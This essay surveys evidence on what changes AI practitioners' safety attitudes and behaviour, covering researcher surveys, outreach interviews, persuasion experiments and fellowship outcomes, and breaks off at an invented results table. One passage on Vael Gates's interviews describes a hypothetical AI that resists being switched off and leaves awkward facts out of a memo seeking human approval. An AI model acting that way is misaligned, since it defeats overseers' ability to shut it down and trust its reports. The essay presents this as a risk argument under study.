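# What changes AI practitioners' minds, and their behavior, on safety practices

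## Stated attitudes, reported action and observed behavior

An AI practitioner is anyone whose work shapes how an organization builds or releases an AI system. The term covers researchers who design training methods, engineers who write the code, data scientists, product managers who set launch dates, and executives who approve those dates. Many efforts to make AI development safer are aimed at these people because they make the daily decisions about AI systems. These efforts include private conversations, courses and fellowships, codes of conduct, conference rules, software tools, company requirements, and petitions from colleagues.

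These efforts aim to spread safety practices, meaning repeatable steps that reduce the harm an AI system may do. A team can test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. It can also do fairness testing, which checks whether the model treats some groups of people worse than others, and keep written records of where the training data came from and how the model performed. Researchers can discuss how a finding could be misused before they publish it. A company can halt a training run when a warning sign appears.

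Safety practices take time, and some can make a company miss its launch date. Practitioners can agree that these practices matter without adopting them. Claims about what changes practitioners' conduct therefore depend heavily on whether the evaluator measured stated attitudes, reported action or observed behavior.

### Five levels of evidence

Imagine a company runs a one-day workshop on testing models before release. Two hundred engineers apply for 100 places, and the company chooses the attendees at random.

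| Level of evidence | What the evaluator knows | Result for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | What people say they believe or value | On the feedback form, 90 of the 100 engineers agree that testing before release is important |
| Self-reported action | What people say they did, with no outside check | Three months later, 55 say they have run such a test |
| Observed behavior | What people did, according to code, documents, decisions or records | Company records contain test reports from 30 |
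| Observed behavior against a comparison group | What similar people did without the workshop | Of the 100 engineers who lost the draw, 22 filed reports |
| A difference that lasts | The same comparison after a longer period | In the same quarter a year later, 24 attendees and 23 of the others file reports |

The comparison supports a gain of eight engineers in a hundred, whereas a manager who read only the feedback form would report a success rate of 90 percent. A year later, the gain has almost vanished. Because the groups are so small, even the initial result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 20 in a hundred.

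The early numbers look so good partly because people tend to give the answer they think the asker wants. The engineers filled in the form after a day with instructors who clearly hoped they would say yes. An engineer who ran half a test, or ran one before the workshop, may also count it in good faith when answering the follow-up email.

Self-selection can also distort the comparison, because people who already agree with a program are more likely to sign up for it. Suppose the company had compared the attendees with engineers who ignored the invitation, only 12 in 100 of whom had filed a report. The gap would have been 18 reports per 100 engineers instead of eight, and most of it would have reflected who applied. Drawing names from the applicants solves this problem because winners and losers were equally keen to attend.

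Measuring the workshop's effect also requires estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without it. Suppose 10 of the 100 attendees had filed reports in the quarter before the workshop, and that number tripled to 30 afterward. Among the engineers who lost the draw, the number also started at 10 and rose to 22, because the company had meanwhile added a testing step to its release checklist. Twelve of the attendees' 20 extra reports would therefore probably have come in anyway.

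A comparison group only estimates the counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly. If attendees passed on what they had learned to colleagues who lost the draw, the comparison would understate the workshop's effect. For a single event, such as one company's decision to delay one model, there is usually no proper comparison group, so the estimate has to be based on the timing, the documents and what similar companies did.

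### From intention to behavior

Psychologists have measured the gap between intending to do something and doing it. The standard reference is Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* It pooled the results of 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison condition, and in which the treatment clearly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36.

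A standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another. Reporting results in standard deviations puts them on a common scale, whether the behavior is exercise or voting. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.66 standard deviations places the average treated person above about 75 percent of the comparison group, and a gain of 0.36 places that person above about 64 percent. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

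A little over half of the change in intention therefore showed up in behavior. These were favorable cases, since the 47 experiments exclude every attempt that failed to change intentions. A later review by Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, reports that larger changes in intention went with larger changes in behavior across the 47 experiments, which suggests that persuasion has some effect on behavior. But in 15 further experiments where intentions hardly changed (0.07), behavior still changed by 0.20, so part of the effect must come from something other than intention, such as people's confidence that they can carry out the behavior. Later pooled analyses also found that behavior changed less than intention. In 25 experiments on diet and exercise, intention changed by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. In 11 experiments on exercise alone, the changes were 0.45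 and 0.15.

Conner and Norman also review evidence that intentions predict behavior less well when the goal is difficult and, in most tests, when it conflicts with the person's other goals. For example, an engineer who intends to test a model that the sales team has promised for Friday has a goal that is both difficult and in conflict with another.

If changing people's intentions only partly changes their behavior, it matters which other targets work better. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews the available meta-analyses and ranks targets by how much interventions aimed at them changed behavior. Among individual targets, knowledge ranked last, followed in rising order by general skills, general attitudes, beliefs, emotions, skills specific to the behavior, attitudes toward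 the behavior, and habits. Among social targets, legal and administrative sanctions ranked last and access, meaning whatever makes the behavior easier to carry out, ranked first. Trustworthy institutions, other people's approval, reminders, seeing what others do, material incentives and social support ranked in between.

An odds ratio compares the odds that people act with and without an intervention, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Knowledge interventions had an average odds ratio of 1.11, and interventions on attitudes toward a specific behavior averaged 2.09. At the invented company, where 22 engineers in 100 would file a test report without an intervention, a ratio of 1.11 would raise the number to about 24, and a ratio of 2.09 would raise it to about 37.

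Albarracín and colleagues also explain why surveys overstate how much attitudes affect behavior. People's attitudes correlate with their behavior, but attempts to change general attitudes barely change behavior, possibly because people adjust what they say they value to fit what they already do. Similarly, financial knowledge has a correlation of 0.29 with sensible financial behavior overall, but only 0.09 when researchers measure the knowledge first and the behavior later.

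Neither review is about engineers. Most of the evidence comes from health and environmental behavior, where people largely decide for themselves, whereas an engineer's employer can order or cancel a test. The low rank of legal sanctions in particular may not apply to rules that bind companies. Still, the distinction between general and specific attitudes is useful for AI. The evidence gives more reason to expect action from an attitude toward a specific behavior, such as "I should run this test before this release," than from a general one, such as "Safety matters."

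### What AI researchers say, and what they publish

Most surveys of AI researchers ask them to predict the technology's progress. Fewer ask about their attitudes, including general attitudes toward safety. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, up from 49 percent in a 2016 survey, though some of the rise may come from the surveys' different definitions of safety. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Thirty-one percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

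That last figure is a prediction people made about themselves without having to act on it, so it belongs at the lowest level of evidence. The sample is also limited, because only 17 percent of those contacted replied. Those who replied were more likely than the rest to work in universities, while people in companies make many of the decisions that matter most.

Conference papers provide a record of behavior. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted from 2019 onward by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, another large conference. In 2019, the year of the survey, 0.3 percent of the papers were about AI safety. That is far below the survey's 68 percent, even allowing for differences in what the two figures measure. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust, and a researcher can sincerely want more safety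 work while hoping that somebody else will do it.

By 2026 the share had reached 8.3 percent, with that year's NeurIPS papers not yet out. This is a large change in observed behavior, but its cause can't be identified without a comparison group. Researchers may have changed their minds, new funding and new people may have arrived, or models may have become capable enough to give safety researchers more to study.

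The 2016 survey was the first in a series by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers and was published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). TIME (2024) reported that respondents again agreed that safety research deserves more priority. The title of the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, summarizes the respondents' mood.

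A larger survey from the same summer found less alarm among researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When asked for their single biggest worry, 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The most common answer, at about 11 percent, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, which they think hides how varied and uncertain researchers' concerns are.

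The results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a researcher can want more safety research while being optimistic about AI and worrying mainly about fraud. People can favor safety without giving anything up when asked about priorities, but they have to choose when asked for their single greatest worry. Low response is a weakness here too. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers, and the number of replies they analyzed was about 4 percent of that.

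Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. That is a stronger position than wanting more safety research, but because the question changed, the result can't be used to show a trend since 2019. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Signing a public statement exposes a person more than answering a survey does, but it is still a stated attitude, and the request is for governments to act.

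### How thin the experimental record is

Researchers have studied practitioners inside companies mostly by talking to them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of "responsible AI", the name companies commonly use for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in their products. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

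Interviews are a good way to learn why an engineer skipped a test, but a poor way to establish how many engineers skip tests or whether a training course would change that number. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown but does not always lead practitioners to prioritize it in daily work. One study they cite interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and found that they had come to see AI ethics as a more important issue in their field. Few studies in this literature follow the same people over time, and this one recorded what participants said without observing what they did.

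The count probably understates how much is known about behavior, because Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed research with human participants, which excludes studies that analyzed only code or published company documents. But such studies would reach only the third level of evidence unless they also had a comparison group. For most of the methods people now use to influence AI practitioners, no one has run a randomized experiment like the workshop with names drawn from a hat.

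### Six views of what works

With so little direct evidence, people who want safer AI development disagree about where to put their effort. Their positions fall into six broad views:

1. Good arguments change minds, and practitioners who come to understand a risk will act on it.
2. Fellowships and courses change who does the work, by bringing new people into AI safety.
3. Failures change minds where arguments do not, because an accident makes a risk hard to dismiss.
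4. Professional norms change practice, since people keep to rules when they expect their colleagues to keep to them and to disapprove of anyone who does not.
5. Tools, incentives and requirements change behavior first, and beliefs may follow later.
6. Employees change companies from within, by argument, petition, public dissent or resignation.

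## The view that good arguments change minds

People who talk to AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI often find that nobody has explained the subject to those researchers before. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students, that Marius Hobbhahn had while studying in Tübingen, Germany. Most people were more open than he expected. They accepted that there was a problem, asked questions and often wanted to know how they could contribute. Talk of human extinction put many of them off, but they stayed interested in technical problems, such as the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers.

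On this view, researchers fail to act more from ignorance than from disagreement. A colleague who knows the technical work can answer each objection as it comes up, which an article can't do. Hobbhahn's own rule was "explain don't convince", which meant saying why some people are worried, showing how the listener's research could connect to the problem, and leaving the decision to them. He thinks it matters whether researchers take safety research seriously even if they don't change their own work, because they still review papers, advise on funding and teach.

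One objection is that information rarely changes behavior. Knowledge came last among the individual targets that Albarracín and colleagues ranked. But a good conversation can also include proposals for what someone could do. Hobbhahn would suggest, for example, that someone who trains AI systems through rewards could study how to design those rewards. Such a proposal is closer to the specific attitudes that ranked higher.

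Still, Hobbhahn found that people rarely changed what they did, even when they agreed the problem was serious and knew they could help. Publishing in a small, unfamiliar field could hurt their careers. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety research, which would raise a count of safety papers without changing the work.

### Ninety-seven interviews and a follow-up

The most detailed record of such conversations comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked in universities, 21 in companies, seven in both and three in research institutes. Their median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group, so the findings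 apply more to junior academics than to the people who decide when a company releases a model. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

Gates asked each person to imagine an AI system capable enough to run a company, then presented two arguments. The first was that such a system would not pursue exactly what its designers wanted, and that this would be dangerous. A designer might tell it to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to turn that into a precise mathematical goal. The second was that the system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. If it had to write a memo to get human approval for a plan, it might leave out awkward facts.

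Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 called that one valid. These are high estimates of agreement, because the analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing, including at least 18 people who called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

Many who rejected the first argument expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or thought testing would catch faults before release. Some pointed out that people don't do exactly what others want either, and that society copes. The usual replies to the second argument were that designers would not create such an incentive and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people said misuse worried them more than either scenario, which fits the later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

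Of the 55 people who gave an answer about working on alignment themselves, three already did and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested said it wasn't their problem, and others wanted to see failures in current systems first.

At the end of July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to request permission to share their transcripts and ask two yes-or-no questions. Gates did not contact the other 11 again because they had already given permission. Eighty-two people replied, an unusually high rate.

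| Follow-up question | Yes | Share of the 82 who replied | Share of all 97 interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 | 51% | 43% |
| Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 | 15% | 12% |

The last column is a minimum, since it treats everyone who gave no answer as a "no".

If those 12 answers are accurate, the interviews were an unusually quick way to influence members of a profession. The 82 people who replied account for roughly 70 hours of conversation, or about one new action for every six hours, not counting the time spent arranging and preparing the interviews.

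The answers are hard to interpret, though. The first question did not cover the direction in which beliefs had changed. Of the 47 respondents who had called the first argument valid, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). People who were not persuaded were somewhat more likely to say the interview had stayed with them. They may have found it interesting, or come away with better reasons for their doubts.

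New actions weren't clearly linked to agreement either. Nine of the 47 respondents who accepted the first argument reported a new action, compared with three of the other 35. The pattern reversed for the second argument. Five of the 46 who accepted it reported a new action, compared with seven of the other 36. None of the 11 respondents who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action, while seven of the 28 who had said no to such work did. These groups are too small to support much theory, but the results give no sign that Gates could have predicted who would act by asking who was interested.

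It is also unclear what the actions were. Some respondents added notes that mentioned projects or decisions, but a "yes" could cover anything from starting a study to raising the subject with a colleague. To answer, respondents also had to estimate what they would have done without the interview. Gates listed a friendly manner, familiarity with the arguments and signs of academic status among the things that probably helped the interviews go well, but these qualities can also make people reluctant to tell their interviewer that the conversation made no difference.

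Gates and the other analysts acknowledged further weaknesses. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and tended to skip some with people who seemed frustrated or unconvinced. For example, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something during the interview, but Gates had mostly avoided asking those who seemed unlikely to say yes. One person did most of the categorizing of answers, without blinding, and Gates did not check all of it.

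### Reaching more researchers

One interviewer can't talk to everyone in a profession, so Gates and Collin Burns, another researcher, tested which introductions to AI risk might work in writing or on video. In a small pilot, 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences rated a set of materials on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, got the highest ratings. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that are popular among people already worried about AI got low ratings. The respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

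Critics pointed out that Steinhardt's series says little about existential risk, so respondents may have rated highest whatever required them to accept the least. Gates's own talk also scored well, but respondents knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. The pilot is useful as advice about tone, but it included no question about whether anything had changed a reader's mind, and a researcher can enjoy an article without becoming any more or less worried.

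Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-on-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals. On the calls, Arkose introduced the risks, discussed research related to the person's expertise and suggested jobs, grants or training. It spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, for an average of 37 minutes, and had only one call with 96 percent of them. It then closed for lack of funding.

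Arkose reported that 52 percent of the 311 professionals gave feedback straight after the call, and that 78 percent of those respondents said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41 percent of the whole group, or some 126 people. The others' views at that point are unknown, so the share of all 311 who would have said yes could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the others felt that effect, to 89 percent, if all of them did.

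"Accelerated" covers a wide range too. An earlier Arkose update, based on 86 answers from its first 161 calls, gave a breakdown:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of the 86 who answered | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up their work on AI safety by up to 3 months | 61.6% | 53 |
| Speeds it up by 3 to 12 months | 13.9% | 12 |
| Significantly changes their trajectory | 3.5% | 3 |

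People were asked how much they thought the call would change their involvement. Their answers are predictions made within minutes of a friendly conversation, so they count as stated attitudes rather than behavior. Only three people in the first 161 calls are known to have expected a significant change of direction.

Self-selection was also strong. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3 percent responded, or about 23 per thousand invitations. If all 23 had calls and answered like the other callers, about nine would be known to have reported an acceleration, most of them of three months or less. These are probably the people in the thousand who were already most curious about AI safety, and some would have found their way into it without a call. Arkose offered further help, and 114 callers set goals for a later check-in, which at least suggests some intention to follow through.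 When a reader asked about career changes and publications, Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share specific successes.

### Does familiarity lead to concern?

In surveys, researchers who know the arguments worry more, as we would expect if ignorance keeps the others from worrying. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI academics, engineers and safety researchers, about a tenth of those he contacted. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as staying switched on. It covers Gates's second argument. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning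 ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But concern can also lead to familiarity, because people read about things that worry them, and a person's job can produce both. About 9 percent of his sample were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. They knew the vocabulary, and their average rating of the claim that risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and ratings of that claim was -0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. A small group that differs this much from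 everyone else could produce much of this weak correlation.

*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers who had thought extensively about human-level AI were more sympathetic to alignment research. But they weren't randomly assigned to think about it, so the finding doesn't show whether doing so made them more sympathetic.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading arguments changes opinions. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The third was an older warning about technology in general, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level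 AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and strongly contrasting passages drew similar responses. Only 87 people took part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which people who favor long conversations would not expect to have much effect.

A live event produced a clearer change, among a friendlier audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none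 lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

That pattern fits the claim that arguments work best on people who are new to them. But Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and concern before the talk, which is some evidence against the idea that ignorance explains skepticism. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event on AI and extinction, and most of them were not academics. They gave their second answers in the same room, minutes after hearing the speaker, so the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted.

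### Arguments and managers' choices

Outreach usually aims to change beliefs about risk, but a larger randomized study on fairness, an older concern in AI ethics, looked at decisions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, recruited about 500 US adults with management experience for each of two experiments. Participants read two business cases, one about a hiring algorithm and one about a loan-approval algorithm, and said whether the company should adopt the algorithm. In both cases, the algorithm's results differed by sex or race, but by less than the human decisions it would replace. Some participants saw that comparison, some could click to see it, and the rest were not told about it.

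Before the second case, a random third of the managers in the first experiment read a published opinion article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable. Another third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing. The first article lowered support for adoption by 0.28 standard deviations, which left its average reader less favorable to the algorithm than about 61 percent of the managers who read nothing. The second article raised support by 0.19 standard deviations. A single article can therefore change what managers recommend, at least within the hour and for a hypothetical company.

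Managers who read that bias was unavoidable turned toward human review, even though the human decisions in these cases were more unequal. That shift is a problem for anyone who wants AI to do less harm. The managers also expected the algorithm to bring more lawsuits and bad publicity, so part of the effect may have come from fear for the company rather than concern for the people the algorithm would treat unfairly.

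The second experiment raises doubts about how much the quality of an argument matters. Cowgill and colleagues gave managers an expert's report for or against the algorithm. Some received a version that repeated the same statements in mathematical notation, used the typeface of a scientific paper, and credited a physicist instead of a sociologist. These changes strengthened the negative report's effect by 0.21 standard deviations and the positive report's by 0.27, which is about the effect a whole opinion article had. If presentation persuades people as well as reasons do, a change of mind is weak evidence that the listener understood the argument, and people with worse arguments can use the same methods.

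### Long debates between informed people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 participants argued for weeks, rather than reading a short article or having a single conversation. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

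Some readers blamed the earlier result on shallow engagement, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, questioned outside experts and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position.

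The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but not mainly because of the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

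Each side could state the other's best arguments about as well as the other side could, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate. They differed over what counts as evidence. The skeptics gave long chains of theoretical reasoning less weight than the worried group did, because they distrusted them, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, which suggests that people judge an argument partly by who else accepts it.

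This is the best evidence against the view that good arguments change minds, but it comes from an unusually hard test. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, and all the skeptics had taken part in the earlier tournament. Outreach, by contrast, is meant for people with no settled opinion. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters rather than domain experts, and nobody asked them to adopt a safety practice.

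The gap in probabilities may also matter less for practice than it seems. Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. An engineer can test a model before release without believing that catastrophe is likely. An outreach program could persuade people to run the test without changing anyone's forecast, though none of these studies checked whether that happens.

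The case for persuasion therefore rests on self-reported action, the second of the five levels of evidence, and mainly on 12 researchers who answered "yes" to an email. The experiments by Field and by Cowgill and colleagues had comparison groups, but they measured opinions and choices in imaginary cases. A proper test of conversations with AI researchers would need a manageable number of people. Suppose that 5 percent of willing researchers would take some visible step, such as starting a safety project, without a conversation, and 15 percent would do so with one. A test with about 140 people in each group would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and Arkose alone spoke to 311.

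## The view that fellowships and courses change who does the work

Marius Hobbhahn found that his conversations with academics rarely changed what they did, but he later changed his own career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes how he paused his PhD and joined a research fellowship called MATS in early 2023. He concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for hidden misaligned goals, and founded Apollo Research to do that testing. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS."

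People who favor training programs expect practice to change mostly through newcomers. Established researchers have publications, colleagues and funding in an existing subject, so few switch. Students and young engineers have less to lose, and a program can give them the knowledge, specific research question and some of the incentive that Gates's interested interviewees said they lacked. As these newcomers take jobs in safety organizations and AI companies, more of the people doing the work will already see safety practices as part of it.

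Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to draw people into work on catastrophic risks. She argues that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career achieves almost twice as much as by working alone. This holds only if such people are reasonably easy to recruit, and her main evidence that they are is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on these risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 percent named a program or organization that her team funded. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the funder's survey in arguing that the field would have grown much less without such efforts.

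The survey reached only people who had ended up in the field or close to it. People who attended the same student groups but went into banking, for example, were not in the sample, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often a program changes a career. The figure is also better evidence about early contact than about fellowships, since 82 people named a university group and six named MATS, which was then still new.

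### From application to job

MATS is the best documented of the fellowships. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program (MATS, 2026). A language model removed people who clearly fell short and scored the rest, and the top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors. The mentors ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 initial applicants.

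MATS mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits and government institutes. Each fellow spends 12 weeks on a research project, in Berkeley, in London or remotely. MATS provides a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager who helps keep the project on track. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to 12 months, during which many turn their results into papers.

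MATS doesn't promise fellows a job, but a mentor who has supervised a fellow for three months can give the kind of endorsement employers value. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They put more trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, than in credentials, interviews or publications.

Other programs take people at different stages. ARENA teaches machine learning engineering to about 30 people at a time. BlueDot Impact runs courses for people new to the subject, and AI Safety Camp puts participants into small teams that work with a mentor for several weeks. Weronika Żurek estimates in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

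### Where alumni went

A job is easier to verify than a change of mind, which gives this view an advantage over the last one. The published figures are high:

| Source | People covered | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first half of 2024 | Alumni of its first four programs | 72 people, 46% | 78% working on alignment |
| MATS, about December 2024 | 36 people who did an extension that year | 18 people, 50% | 61% working full-time on AI safety |
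| MATS, third quarter of 2025 | Alumni of all its programs to date | 123 people, rate not given | 50% to 80% or more at AI safety organizations, depending on the program |
| Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | Alumni of nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% working in AI safety |

The 78 percent in the first row includes 49 percent who had jobs or internships and 29 percent who were doing independent research, which is often precarious. Together they are about 56 people. The percentage leaves out 85 of the roughly 157 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what those 85 were doing.

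It is probably nearer the top of that range. MATS now says that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and Clay found a similar figure across nine programs without relying on survey responses. But he worked quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and could find only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who had left the field may have had less reason to list it. Żurek advises caution about his figure and suspects that short or remote programs do worse.

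The smaller follow-up was less encouraging. Three of the 18 people who replied had no paid position five months after the extension ended. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one of them doing so.

The 2025 survey is the hardest to use. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. In a table in the same analysis, the share working at AI safety organizations is 83 to 100 percent for each program, which is higher than the range in the written summary. At least half of each group is also listed as working at a frontier company, so the categories must overlap.

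### Two tests for a placement

Even an accurate count of alumni would not show what they would have done without the program. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to the field audited the published evidence from 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a group of participants started. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it counted.

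The audit proposed two tests for whether a placement adds anything to the field. Suppose an engineer finishes a fellowship and joins a safety nonprofit. The first test is whether she would have found a similar job without the fellowship. If she would have found one three months later, the program added three months of her work to the field. The second test is whether someone equally good would have filled the role. If the nonprofit had a runner-up who would have done just as well, the fellowship mostly determined which of them got the job. This effect is called displacement, and a program can have an excellent placement rate even if it produces little besides displacement.

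The evidence on the first test is what alumni say about themselves. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78 percent said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is such a weak claim. Thirty percent would have taken part without a stipend, which the auditor took as a sign that many would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid may still have no access to a good mentor outside the program.

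There is less evidence on displacement. The employers MATS interviewed described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. If the supply of supervisors limits the number of junior jobs, training another junior researcher will mainly change who gets hired. Some of what alumni value about MATS also fits with displacement, because a résumé or reference helps a candidate beat other candidates whether or not it improves the research. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor.

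Still, displacement is unlikely to be complete. Employers told MATS that they wait for people who need little supervision, so training such people may fill positions that would otherwise stay empty. Programs also save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. Roughly 10 percent of MATS alumni have co-founded organizations, which have created jobs but may compete with existing organizations for grants.

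### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Oversubscribed programs already have the makings of a comparison group, because they score applicants and reject most of them. The auditor suggested a method called regression discontinuity, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Imagine a program that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. An evaluator would take four steps:

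1. Choose an outcome before seeing any results, such as working full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Look up that outcome for rejected as well as admitted applicants, using public records where possible.
3. Fit a line to the results on each side of the cutoff, since people with higher scores may do better with or without the program.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.

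The invented results might look like this:

| Application score | Admitted | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
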